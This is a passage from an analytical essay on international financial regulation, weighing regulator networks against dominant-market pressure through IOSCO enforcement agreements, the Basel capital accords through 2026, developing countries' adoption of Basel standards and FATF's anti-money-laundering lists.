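Verdier also concluded that this informal system survives because it suits three groups. Regulators keep their authority and discretion at home. The financial industry gets some common rules without expensive new rules on bank soundness. The governments of great powers, he argues, prefer fragmented arrangements to strong collective institutions.

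That last claim seems to conflict with Simmons's, since she expects the dominant market to back a strong institution when resistance abroad seriously harms it. Both could be right if great powers want strong institutions only for problems that arise mostly in other countries. The failure of an international bank is not such a problem, because the bank could easily be American, and an institution with the power to divide the losses might make the United States bear part of them.

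### The securities agreements that Simmons did not expect

Verdier counts mutual help with enforcement as a success, and Simmons's predictions did worst in this area. An adviser in one country may tell a fund manager in a second to buy shares in a third and offset the position in a fourth. A regulator investigating fraud may then need records that only foreign authorities can obtain. Those authorities have reasons to refuse, since their firms dislike revealing confidential positions and their governments may resent another country's attempt to prosecute their citizens for trades made at home. Simmons therefore saw little incentive for other countries to follow the United States on enforcement.

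The SEC nonetheless began signing memoranda of understanding with foreign regulators in 1986. These are not legally binding. In a typical one, each regulator promises to pass on information that may point to a breach of the other's laws, and a few also allow each side to inspect fund managers in the other's jurisdiction. According to Simmons, American regulators had more than 90 such agreements on record with IOSCO by the end of 1997, compared with 45 for the British, 28 for the French, 17 for the Spanish, 14 for the Italians and 4 for the Japanese.

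Regulators from only 49 countries had entered into agreements of this kind, so the Americans must have signed more than one of their ninety agreements with some countries. Even so, this was a good deal more cooperation than the theory implied.

Simmons explains the result partly by the harm she had underestimated and partly by the fact that remedying it through informal deals with the most important countries took little effort. Later agreements also became easier to write because regulators could copy a tested model. This explanation is plausible, but she developed it after seeing the result.

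Defenders of networks can also cite IOSCO, which circulated model agreements for sharing evidence and encouraged its members to use them. But two regulators who share evidence each get something they need, which is reason enough to sign even if neither has changed its mind.

Market size alone explains the national totals poorly. In 1999 the companies on Tokyo's exchanges were worth $4.5 trillion and those on London's $3 trillion, yet British regulators had made about eleven times as many agreements as Japanese regulators. Domestic institutions probably explain some of the gap, since legal obstacles kept Japan out of the 1996 agreement. Germany's regulators began signing agreements only in 1995, because the federal states had previously supervised its exchanges. Both cases support Bach and Newman's point about regulatory capacity.

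IOSCO later did more than Simmons had expected of a body she considered passive, with a "ridiculously broad" membership. In 2002 it established its first multilateral agreement on enforcement, which concerned the prosecution of offences. Simmons had thought bilateral deals would be enough for this. Regulators signed an enhanced version of the agreement in May 2019, according to the CFTC (2019), which oversees American futures markets. By then the SEC, the CFTC and 121 other regulators had joined the 2002 agreement, according to a legal memo on LexBlog.

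Some of those regulators signed under pressure. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU* describes a plan to offer technical help to members that had not signed, to name them on a public watch list from January 2013, and to consider reducing their influence over IOSCO's decisions. The help is the kind Slaughter had in mind. The watch list is mild political pressure, and it slightly weakens Verdier's objection, because members of an informal body had found a way to penalize holdouts. The agreement also seems to have changed what regulators did. Roger Silvers reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2018 that it had improved the enforcement of securities laws across borders.

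### The spread of insider trading rules

*Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (Bach and Newman 2010) provides the most systematic evidence. It uses data on insider trading rules in 116 countries from 1977 to 2006 to test statistically whether contact between regulators was related to changes in national policy. It distinguishes direct ties to powerful regulators from membership of IOSCO, and adopting a rule from enforcing it.

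Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt insider trading rules, and IOSCO members were more likely to enforce the rules they had adopted. Each theory has trouble explaining one of these findings. Market pressure alone does not obviously explain why enforcement should be linked to membership of IOSCO, which has no power over investors. It is also odd that adoption should be linked to ties with powerful regulators if regulators were simply persuading one another as equals.

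The link between direct ties and adoption does little to show whether persuasion or the influence of the dominant market led countries to adopt the rules. A country whose companies want to raise money in New York has more reason to deal with the SEC and also more reason to copy American rules. The SEC can argue for its rules and train foreign regulators, but it can also set conditions on its cooperation. A government might pass an insider trading law to qualify for an agreement with the SEC, in which case the hope of a tie would have caused the law.

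Membership of IOSCO raises a similar difficulty, because countries choose whether to join. Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, themselves say that the question of who joins a network logically comes first. An invented example shows how a simple comparison could mislead. Suppose 50 countries are keen to attract foreign investors, 50 are not, and membership has no effect. Among the keen countries, 40 countries join the network and 60 percent enforce their rules. Among the others, 10 countries join and 20 percent enforce their rules.

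- Members: (0.6 × 40) + (0.2 × 10) = 26 of 50 enforce, or 52 percent
- Non-members: (0.6 × 10) + (0.2 × 40) = 14 of 50 enforce, or 28 percent

Members are nearly twice as likely as non-members to enforce, although the network has had no effect. Statistical methods can correct for this if researchers can measure how keen each country is, but that is difficult.

Investors may also care about enforcement. In *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had insider trading laws, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under them. Passing a law did not change what companies had to pay to raise money from shareholders, but that cost fell significantly after the first prosecution. A government that wanted its companies to raise money more cheaply therefore had a market reason to enforce its law, even if its regulators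 had learned nothing at IOSCO. The link that Bach and Newman found between membership and enforcement still supports the network theory better than their other finding does, but it is not conclusive.

### Telling persuasion from market pressure

When a country that does little business abroad adopts a foreign rule, this can be evidence of persuasion, but a poor country may also copy a rule in the hope of attracting its first foreign investors. Practices that investors cannot observe provide stronger evidence. If a supervisor adopts a foreign method for confidential inspections and keeps using it, market pressure is an unlikely reason.

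The timing of policy changes can also help distinguish persuasion from market pressure. If persuasion matters, countries should tend to change their policies soon after their officials join a network or return from a training course, even when borrowing costs and access to foreign markets have stayed the same. If market pressure matters more, the changes should follow a loss of business or a rise in borrowing costs, and they should also appear in countries whose regulators have few foreign contacts. Researchers would have to check that a government had not decided to adopt the rule before sending its officials on the course.

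Enforcement can help distinguish persuasion from market pressure when investors cannot tell whether a rule is being applied. A government that responds only to market pressure then has a reason to pass the law but not spend money applying it. A regulator who believes in the rule will try to apply it anyway, as far as her budget and minister allow. Bhattacharya and Daouk's findings suggest that insider trading prosecutions are a poor test because investors notice them. Routine surveillance of trading would be a better one.

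Even good evidence that regulators persuade one another would not show whose ideas had spread. Of the 49 countries in Simmons's count of securities agreements, 21 had signed their first with the United States. Russia signed its first with the SEC, and China signed its second with the SEC after signing its first with Hong Kong. Newman and Zaring (2013) observe in *Regulatory Networks* that scholars of international relations have paid particular attention to how power is used inside networks. An SEC official who teaches a course for foreign regulators will mostly teach what the SEC does, and such courses are also compatible with Simmons's theory. A follower's regulator may therefore be sincerely persuaded to adopt the dominant market's rule.

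The influence of international standards on the dominant markets is better evidence for the network theory. Newman and Posner, in *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation*, argue that the United States and the European Union wanted similar financial rules before the 2008 crisis partly because non-binding international standards had influenced domestic politics in both. Newman and Posner (2015), in *Transnational Governance and US Regulation*, find that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 drew more on international standards than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did. If they are right, the networks partly shaped the dominant market's first move, which Simmons takes as given. However, two laws passed after different crises are weak evidence for so large a claim, and American officials sat on the committees that wrote many of the international standards.

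## Why American and British regulators wanted common bank capital rules, and whether they kept to them

Simmons's theory begins after a dominant market has changed its own rule and does not explain why it did so. For bank capital, the reasons matter because they affect how long regulators would keep supporting stricter rules. If American and British regulators wanted these rules because thinly capitalized foreign banks endangered their own banks, their support should last as long as banks lend across borders. But if they mainly wanted to satisfy an angry legislature or slow down Japanese competitors, they could lose interest once the legislature did or the competitors weakened.

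### From the debt crisis to the accord

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries soon followed. The political scientist Thomas Oatley writes in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that the nine largest American banks had lent the equivalent of 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. Losing about 71 percent of those loans would have wiped out their capital. Among the dozen largest banks, loans to five indebted Latin American countries ranged from 83 to 263 percent of capital. For a bank at the top of that range, losing about 38 percent of these loans would have wiped out its capital.

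The American government wanted the International Monetary Fund to lend to the debtor countries so that they could keep paying the banks. The fund needed to increase its resources by 47 percent to do this, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to pay but demanded in return that regulators make the banks hold more capital. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 also directed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Paul Volcker, and the treasury secretary, Donald Regan, to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital. In May 1984 Volcker and Regan signed a paper on how to do this.

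American banks objected that stricter rules would help their foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks, which made more than a third of international loans by the late 1980s. According to Oatley, Congress responded by linking higher capital requirements at home to an international agreement.

The Basel Committee made slow progress, partly because its members disagreed about what counted as capital. In January 1986 the Federal Reserve proposed a new capital measure that accounted for the riskiness of a bank's assets, as the Bank of England's measure already did. The two central banks then worked out a joint version, which American and British regulators published in January 1987 without waiting for the rest of the committee.

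This put the other members in a difficult position because any ambitious international bank needed offices in New York and London. If the two countries applied their standard to foreign banks there, Japanese banks would have to meet it even if Japan refused to adopt it. In Bach and Newman's terms, the Americans and British had changed the reversion point, meaning the outcome if negotiations failed. In August 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that Japan's banks were strengthening their capital in response to American and European pressure.

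The committee published its own proposals in December 1987, and the central bank governors endorsed a final text in July 1988. It covered Luxembourg and the Group of Ten, which by then had eleven members. International banks in these countries had until the end of 1992 to reach the 8 percent minimum.

At least half of the capital had to be Tier 1, which is mostly shareholders' money. The rest could be Tier 2, a looser category that included subordinated debt, meaning loans that the bank repays only after paying its other creditors. Regulators could also let banks count as capital 45 percent of the unrealized gains on shares they owned. This concession was worth a great deal to Japanese banks, which had large holdings in other companies, bought long before at much lower prices.

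### Safety, competitiveness and the cost to Japan

Scholars disagree about why the United States sought common capital rules. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, describes regulators who wanted safer banks but whose governments also wanted to attract financial business. These aims conflict because a bank that holds less capital can charge less than its rivals.

Kapstein compares two banks with $100 in assets each, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. He assumes that shareholders demand a 50 percent return, which exaggerates the advantage. If they demand a more ordinary 15 percent, and the second bank borrows the missing $2.50 at 8 percent, its advantage is about $0.18 on $100 of assets:

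- Saving on shareholders' returns = 0.15 × 2.50 = 0.375
- Extra interest = 0.08 × 2.50 = 0.20
- Advantage = 0.375 − 0.20 = 0.175

But even this could decide which bank won a large loan when a company had several offers, so a regulator had reason to hesitate before acting alone. Kapstein credits the agreement to market conditions, leadership by powerful states and what he calls consensual knowledge, meaning a shared understanding of the dangers. In 1986 the Bank for International Settlements had published two studies of banks' new financial instruments, including commitments that did not appear on their balance sheets. Kapstein's account gives some support to the network theory, because regulators had spent years learning about the same risks together. But it took American and British leadership to get an agreement.

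Oatley and Nabors (1998) take a much less charitable view in *Redistributive Cooperation*, arguing that American politicians had promised voters stricter rules but did not want to fight their own banks over the cost, so they sought an agreement that would shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. They conclude that the accord offered no joint gains, and that other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial power to prevent them from carrying on as before.

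Oatley also denies that banks needed common rules to be safe, since each government could regulate its own banks and governments could separately agree on who was responsible for a bank that operated in several countries. But a regulator cannot make a foreign bank hold more capital, even if that bank's failure would hurt banks at home. The regulator could instead limit how much domestic banks lend to the foreign bank. That would work with a minor bank, but it would be awkward with Japanese banks when they were among the largest in the world.

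Singer's theory, set out in *Capital Rules* and his 2007 book *Regulating Capital*, focuses on the regulators. A legislature usually leaves them alone, but it may intervene if bank failures alarm voters or if banks complain that the rules are ruining them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Congress will accept any capital requirement of at least 5 percent, and that American banks will tolerate up to 6 percent while their Japanese rivals hold 4 percent. The regulator can choose 5.5 percent and doesn't need foreign help.

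Then a debt crisis makes Congress insist on at least 7 percent. No requirement now satisfies both Congress and the banks. But if Japanese banks had to hold 8 percent, American banks would tolerate 8 percent too, and the regulator could satisfy both again. Singer therefore expects regulators to seek common rules when they cannot meet a demand for stability through domestic rules alone without making their banks less competitive.

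| Explanation | Why the United States wanted a common rule | Who should gain | When, by implication, its interest should fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapstein | To make banks safer without losing business to laxer countries | All the countries that take part | When regulators no longer see a shared danger |
| Oatley and Nabors | To make foreign banks bear the cost of reforms at home | American banks, at the expense of Japanese banks | When the rule no longer holds back foreign rivals |
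| Singer | To satisfy Congress and the banks at the same time | Regulators, who avoid intervention by the legislature | When either pressure eases |

The order of events favours Singer over Kapstein on why the United States sought a common standard. The Basel Committee had existed since 1974, and its members had known for years that banks' capital was thin, but the United States began to press for a standard only after Congress had demanded action. The members' shared knowledge may have shaped the rule without prompting the Americans to seek it.

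Oatley and Nabors's argument explains Britain's role less well, since the wishes of the American Congress do not explain why the Bank of England took part. Singer's theory explains this better. In 1984 the Bank of England had to rescue Johnson Matthey Bankers, a London bank, and Parliament then criticized it severely. British regulators, like American ones, had a reason to look strict and to worry about the business London could lose.

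### What happened to the banks

If the accord transferred wealth from Japanese to American banks, the banks' share prices should reflect it. Economists test such claims with event studies. They first estimate how a bank's shares normally move with the stock market. If the shares would normally have risen 1 percent on the day of an announcement but rose 4 percent, economists attribute the other 3 percent to the news.

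In *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, Wagster (1996) found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63 percent, while shareholders in other banks neither gained nor lost significantly. This is the opposite of what Oatley and Nabors's argument would suggest. Wagster concluded that the accord had failed to achieve the regulators' ulterior goal of removing Japanese banks' advantage in the cost of funds.

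This is strong evidence against the claim that the accord transferred wealth to American shareholders, at least as investors saw it at the time. It is weaker evidence about what American politicians intended, because they may have set out to hurt Japanese banks and then made concessions, such as the one on unrealized gains, to get Japan to sign.

An event study also compares the news with what investors expected beforehand, not with a world in which nobody had proposed an accord. Suppose a Japanese bank's shares are worth 100. Investors then see an even chance that the United States will shut the bank out of New York, which would cut the shares' value to 60, so the price falls to 80. An agreement then removes the threat but costs the bank 5, and the price rises to 95. Shareholders have gained almost 19 percent since the day before the agreement, but they are still worse off than before the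 threat. Gruber's go-it-alone power can produce this pattern. However, to explain a gain as large as 31.63 percent this way, fear of exclusion would have had to push the shares down a long way first.

Another event study, *The wealth effects of the risk based capital requirement* (1990), found that the shares of large banks generally fell when the Basel Committee announced that it intended to impose a minimum capital requirement, and that banks short of capital lost the most. The rule was evidently costly for the banks that would have to change. Whether Japanese banks were short of capital depended on how much of their unrealized gains they could count as capital.

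*Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* (Wagster, Kolari and Cooper, 1996) examined announcements about the choices the accord left to each country. These choices affected banks' value, but taken together they did not systematically favour any one country's banks. That makes it harder to attribute all of the Japanese banks' gain to generous treatment by Japan's regulators, though an average over many announcements could hide one valuable concession.

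The concession soon turned into a liability. The Tokyo stock market lost more than half its value between the end of 1989 and the middle of 1992. Consider a bank with weighted assets of 1,000, Tier 1 capital of 45 and unrealized gains of 100 on its shares:

- Before the fall: capital = 45 + (0.45 × 100) = 90, or 9 percent
- After the gains halve: capital = 45 + (0.45 × 50) = 67.5, or 6.75 percent

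To get back to 8 percent, the bank must raise 12.5 in new capital or cut its weighted assets by about 156. Ito and Sasaki (2002), in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that Japanese banks with lower capital ratios tended to do both between 1990 and 1993, issuing more subordinated debt and reducing their lending.

Some Japanese banks later left the international standard for a domestic requirement of 4 percent. In March 1998 Japan's parliament also let banks count 45 percent of the unrealized gains on their land as capital, which the accord did not allow. The accord eventually held back Japanese banks, but mainly because of a stock market crash that the American negotiators could not have planned. Investors in 1988 could not have priced in the crash either, so Wagster's result provides little evidence about these later costs.

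### The sponsors' record after 1988

The United States applied the 1988 rules, but its banks found ways to reduce their effect. The rules required as much capital for a loan to one of the safest companies as for a loan to a heavily indebted start-up, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up, which paid more interest. Banks could also package their safer loans into securities and move them off the balance sheet, which reduced the capital requirement more than it reduced the risk. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that these securities amounted to more than 25 percent of the total assets of the ten largest American banks, and close to 50 percent at several of them. Verdier treats the accord as a major exception to the usual failure of attempts to raise standards, but one that weakened substantially over time.

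Regulators tried to fix these problems with a second accord, Basel II, published in 2004. It tied capital more closely to risk and let large banks use their own models to estimate that risk. The negotiations were slow because every change favored some banks over others. Oatley reports that German authorities delayed a draft to protect advantages their banks had under the first accord, and that European governments feared American banks would gain most from internal ratings.

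The United States then adopted Basel II late and only in part. American regulators issued their final rule in December 2007, made it compulsory only for the largest international banks and left the rest under the 1988 rules. They did so partly because trial calculations had indicated that required capital would fall sharply at many large banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which has to pay depositors when an American bank fails, was especially worried about this. A dominant market can therefore depart from a common rule because it considers the rule too lax.

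The 2008 financial crisis revived demand for stricter rules. The Basel Committee agreed on the main parts of a third accord, Basel III, in 2010, and the United States adopted most of them in 2013. The committee did not finish the rest until December 2017. Among other changes, the final part limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. If the standard method gives weighted assets of 100 and the bank's model gives 60, the bank must eventually use at least 72.5. An 8 percent requirement then means capital of 5.8 instead of 4.8.

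Members were supposed to start applying this final part in 2022, but the committee postponed the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The United States missed both dates. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a version in July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The agencies estimated that it would raise the requirement for the highest-quality capital by 16 percent at the banks it covered, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks campaigned hard against it. Critics also complained that it went further than the Basel Committee required, according to *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026), by Haas, Aguggia and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight. In 2024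 the Federal Reserve proposed a milder plan, with a 9 percent increase for the banks whose failure would most endanger the world's financial system.

On March 19, 2026, the agencies proposed new rules, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes as the second full attempt to carry out the 2017 agreement. This time capital requirements would fall, by 2.4 percent overall for the largest American banks, according to Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, all the recent proposed and final rules together would reduce required Tier 1 capital by between 5.6 and 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank, compared with the requirements in force in November 2025.

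The new Basel III framework would be mandatory only for the largest and most international banks, according to Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1, 2026 that she expected a vote on the final rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The rules take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*. So even if the vote takes place on time, the United States will start applying the rules more than four years after the revised international deadline.

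The European Union and the United Kingdom were late too. The EU began to apply most of its version of the rules in January 2025. In 2021 the European Commission had estimated that this version would eventually raise banks' minimum requirements by 6.4 to 8.4 percent on average. But the EU twice postponed the part that covers losses from trading, the second time to January 2027. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expected its version to add less than 1 percent to the Tier 1 requirements of major British banks. In January 2025 it postponed the start to January 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about American plans.

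The British explanation shows that a dominant market can influence other countries by not acting. In 1987 the United States and Britain made it harder for other countries to keep lax rules. In 2025 American delay made it harder for Britain to apply a strict rule, because British banks would have had to compete with American banks that did not yet face it.

The Basel standards are minimums, and American requirements were already above them in some respects. The United States can therefore carry out the agreement while reducing its banks' capital requirements, as the agencies proposed in March 2026, so calling this a defection would be too simple. The long delay is harder to defend, because members of the Basel Committee commit to applying its standards on time.

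### When regulators sponsor a common rule

Singer's theory fits this history best. After 1982, and again after 2008, American regulators faced strong demand for safer banks and complaints that strict rules would help foreign competitors. Both times they supported a common standard. By 2026 the demand for safer banks had weakened, but banks still complained about the cost of capital. In the earlier example's terms, Congress would again accept 5 percent, so a regulator who wanted to please the banks could simply lower the American requirement. Bowman defended the March proposals by saying they would leave banks "better positioned to support economic growth" while keeping them safe.

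Singer compares banking with the securities industry, where IOSCO tried in 1992 to agree on common capital requirements for securities firms. The effort failed largely because the SEC opposed it. The SEC belonged to the same dominant market as the Federal Reserve, which gave it the same ability to sponsor a common rule, but it had not been through a comparable crisis and had no urgent need for foreign regulators to change their rules.

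These few cases suggest that leading regulators sponsor common rules when they already face strong pressure to regulate at home and fear that acting alone will make their firms less competitive. Simmons's theory lacks this condition. Both the pressure and the fear are needed, because a regulator under no pressure to be strict can protect her firms by loosening her own rules, and one whose firms have no serious foreign rivals can tighten rules alone.

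Verdier adds that international initiatives usually succeeded when one of three groups (regulators, the financial industry or the great powers) strongly supported them and the other two at least acquiesced. He finds that standards raised after a crisis tend to weaken over time. Basel III suggests that speed matters. The committee agreed on the main parts about two years after the 2008 crisis, and the United States had adopted most of them by the end of 2013. By early December 2026, the United States had still not adopted the part that the committee finished in 2017.

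## Why other countries adopted the rules: bank capital and money laundering

Many countries with no seat on the Basel Committee have adopted large parts of its standards, although they were not obliged to. Nearly every country has also made money laundering a crime, including some that used to profit from taking deposits without asking questions. Copying a capital rule may help a country's banks compete, but ending bank secrecy usually loses them business, so market pressure should do much more to spread capital rules than money laundering rules.

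### Why a thinly capitalized bank pays more to borrow

Banks constantly borrow from one another, and a lender abroad wants to know whether the borrower would survive a bad year. Suppose two banks each have assets of 100, but the first has capital of 8 and the second has capital of 4. Losses use up the first bank's capital in one year out of 100 and the second's in three, and lenders then lose 40 percent of their money.

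- Lenders' average yearly loss at the first bank = 0.01 × 40 percent = 0.4 percent
- Lenders' average yearly loss at the second bank = 0.03 × 40 percent = 1.2 percent

Lenders will therefore charge the second bank about 0.8 percentage points more, which costs it 0.77 a year on borrowings of 96. It saves only 0.28 by replacing 4 of shareholders' money, which costs 15 percent, with loans at an ordinary rate of 8 percent. So the bank with less capital ends up about 0.49 worse off. It may also lose customers, since a company that wants a five-year guarantee needs a bank that will last that long.

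The second bank could hold more capital without a national rule, but outsiders couldn't easily check that it had. A bank can report capital of 8 while hiding loan losses that would reduce it to 3. A familiar rule, applied by a supervisor, gives foreign lenders some reason to believe the reported figure. Foreign regulators also consider a bank's home supervisor when deciding whether to let it open a branch. When economic sanctions on Iran were lifted in January 2016, foreign companies were interested in the country but worried about its banks. Three days later, the governor of Iran's central bank announced that he would move quickly to adopt the latest international standards.

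Lenders penalize a bank much less for low capital if they expect a government to rescue it, and the penalty hardly matters to a bank that takes deposits and lends locally. The incentive to emulate that Simmons describes should therefore be strongest in countries whose banks borrow abroad or want to expand there.

### How far the Basel standards spread

Simmons cites a 1994 survey in which 92 percent of 129 countries reported using a Basel-like method. In an earlier study for Congress, the Federal Reserve (1992) also found widespread adoption, with 20 of 22 foreign countries using risk-based capital rules with the Basel minimums. Brazil and Venezuela were the exceptions.

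Later versions of the Basel accord spread more slowly than the first. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* cites a 2018 survey of 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee, of which 60 still based their rules on the 1988 accord, 10 on Basel II and 30 on Basel III. Making Finance Work for Africa's *Basel standards and developing countries* gives a much higher figure for Basel III, 81 jurisdictions, because it includes any that reported taking steps towards at least one component.

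None of these surveys measures enforcement. Suppose a bank reports weighted assets of 100 and capital of 8, but loans worth 5 will never be repaid. If the supervisor made the bank write them off, capital would fall to 3 and weighted assets to 95, a ratio of about 3.2 percent. The country has an 8 percent rule whether or not the supervisor does this. An IMF review of its assessments of bank supervision found that countries had strengthened capital rules across the board, but supervision had improved more slowly and many supervisors still lacked independence.

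### Why poorer countries adopted rules written for large banks

The 1988 rules were simple enough for a clerk to apply by hand, but working out a large bank's capital under Basel II can take more than 200 million calculations. The World Bank, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the large economies, advised developing countries with less international banking to get the basics of supervision right first. Yet by 2015, 26 of the 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries in one survey had begun applying parts of Basel II or III.

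*The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones et al., 2020) gives the fullest explanation. It draws on more than 200 interviews and covers ten countries and the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share banking rules. In 2015, only three of these eleven cases had adopted any part of Basel II or III. By January 2019, all except Ethiopia had adopted at least some of it.

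| Case | Who mainly drove the decision | Components of Basel II and III adopted, out of 18 | The authors' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Politicians, later joined by regulators and banks | 14 | Ambitious |
| Rwanda | Politicians | 10 | Ambitious |
| West African union | Its central bank, encouraged by the IMF | 10 | Ambitious |
| Ghana | Politicians | 8 | Ambitious |
| Tanzania | Regulators | 8 | Selective |
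| Kenya | Regulators | 7 | Selective |
| Nigeria | Regulators | 6 | Mock compliance |
| Bolivia | Regulators | 5 | Selective |
| Angola | Politicians | 5 | Mock compliance |
| Vietnam | Politicians | 3 | Mock compliance |
| Ethiopia | Politicians | 0 | None |

Mock compliance means that a government adopts a rule on paper but doesn't enforce it. Market pressure can produce it, as happened in Angola. After a payments crisis in 2009 and a fall in oil prices from 2014, Angolan banks needed to show foreign banks that they were regulated. But the government depended on the support of politically connected Angolans who were getting loans, often without collateral, so it adopted the rules and left the lending largely unchanged.

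Pakistan's banks had more to gain from real compliance, and they championed Basel III as they expanded abroad. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, foreign banks did not push for the standards. They generally adapted to local conditions and took much the same position as domestic banks.

Bolivia is the best evidence for persuasion. It had a left-wing government and banks that did most of their business at home, so foreign lenders could exert little pressure. Its regulators, who had close ties to regulators abroad, still wrote many Basel rules into a 2013 banking law. Politicians then added their own provisions for steering credit. Tanzania's central bank began to prioritize the standards only after 2009, under a new governor with strong international connections.

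Ethiopia shows that such contact may achieve little when politicians want something else. Donors and the IMF had introduced its supervisors to the standards. But the government wanted to direct credit to industry, as South Korea and other East Asian countries had done, and the supervisors saw little use for Basel II or III. Ethiopia also had the least international banking sector of the eleven countries, so both theories would have predicted slow adoption if they accounted for the government's wishes.

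Political ambition explains some decisions better than either theory does. Rwanda's leaders wanted Kigali to become a financial centre. In Ghana, adoption advanced under the New Patriotic Party, which had similar hopes for Accra, and slowed under its rival. Ghana's dependence on foreign capital can't have changed that much with each election. The politicians were responding more to foreign investors they hoped to attract than to ones who were threatening to leave.

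Jones concludes that concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason for adopting the standards. This is evidence against the view that regulators learned from their foreign colleagues that the rules worked. But it is compatible with a weaker form of persuasion, in which regulators come to regard the Basel standards as what a competent regulator uses. Eleven cases are too few to establish how common each motive is. A regulator with many foreign contacts may also worry most about her country's reputation, which would make persuasion and concern for reputation hard to tell apart.

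### China's stricter version

China had joined the Basel Committee in 2009, so it had a say in Basel III, but its regulators went further than the agreement required. From 2013 they required banks to hold the highest-quality capital equal to at least 5 percent of risk-weighted assets, compared with Basel's 4.5 percent. They also set the minimum leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures without weighting for risk, at 4 percent instead of Basel's 3 percent.

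In *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance* (2017), Peter Knaack emphasizes domestic politics in explaining why China exceeded the international bank capital standard. Reform-minded officials used the standard to restrain state-linked banks, which had lent enormous sums after the 2008 crisis, and they valued their reputation among foreign regulators. Market pressure could explain why China met the standard, since its large banks were expanding abroad and wanted foreign regulators to trust them, but the benefits of exceeding it were less obvious.

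A Chinese regulator could tell a bank or a provincial government that China had made a commitment abroad, which was easier than defending the rule as her own idea. The standard therefore strengthened people who already wanted it. Persuading a regulator who didn't want it is a different process, as is market pressure, but all three would look the same in a survey of adopted rules. Chinese banks also moved a good deal of lending into off-balance-sheet investment products, which limited the effect of the stricter ratios.

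### Why money laundering needed a different approach

Bank secrecy becomes more profitable for a country as others give it up, so Simmons expected that the United States would need to use political pressure to spread its money laundering rules. Congress tried this in 1988 with the Kerry Amendment, part of a drug law. The amendment required the Treasury to negotiate agreements under which foreign banks would record dollar cash deposits above $10,000 and make the records available to American investigators. If a country refused to negotiate in good faith, the president could exclude its banks from the systems that settle dollar payments.

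No president carried out the threat. Excluding the banks of a major trading partner would have disrupted payments to American companies and given everybody a reason to settle fewer transactions in dollars. Excluding those of a small offshore centre would have done the United States little harm, but it would also have achieved little if the money moved to another centre. Other rich countries had not agreed to join in, and several had not yet made money laundering a crime themselves. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) point out in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* that Simmons herself thought the United States was unwilling to bear the burden of enforcement and relied instead on peer pressure to embarrass governments.

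The threat became more credible when it applied to single banks. Section 311 of the Patriot Act of 2001 lets the Treasury cut off a foreign bank it considers a money laundering concern, without punishing the bank's whole country. In February 2018 the Treasury proposed to do this to ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail.

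### Peer review and public lists

FATF's members relied on mutual evaluation, in which officials from some countries inspect another country's laws and practices. The founders did not design FATF mainly to punish anyone. According to Case-Ruchala and Nance, its members at first could not even agree to publish a list of countries with good rules.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how FATF evaluates a country today. A team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, studies the country's documents and then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks pass before FATF's members discuss the report, and during that time the team and the country argue over the draft. The members decide the report's final wording, so a government can't settle the matter privately with the team.

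FATF publishes its grey and black lists three times a year. A country on the grey list has agreed to fix its deficiencies under closer monitoring. A country on the black list has made too little progress or isn't cooperating, and FATF may ask members to take countermeasures against it. By 2020 FATF had asked for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

Before it created the present lists, FATF tried a harsher approach. In 2000 and 2001 it named more than 20 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, mostly small ones outside its membership. All of them were off the list by 2006. FATF then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the IMF strongly criticized it.

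### Turkey and the Seychelles

Turkey joined FATF in 1991 but still had no law against money laundering five years later, even though other members had pressed it privately through letters and visits. In September 1996 FATF publicly advised banks to take special care with transactions involving Turkey. Turkey's parliament passed a law that November, and FATF withdrew the warning.

The Seychelles, an island state in the Indian Ocean, was not a member of FATF. In 1995 it passed a law that offered foreigners who invested $10 million or more immunity from prosecution for most crimes committed elsewhere and protected their assets from seizure. FATF issued a warning in February 1996, and foreign governments pressed the Seychelles to withdraw the offer. The government passed a law against money laundering that year and never put the investment scheme into operation, though it didn't repeal the 1995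 law until 2000.

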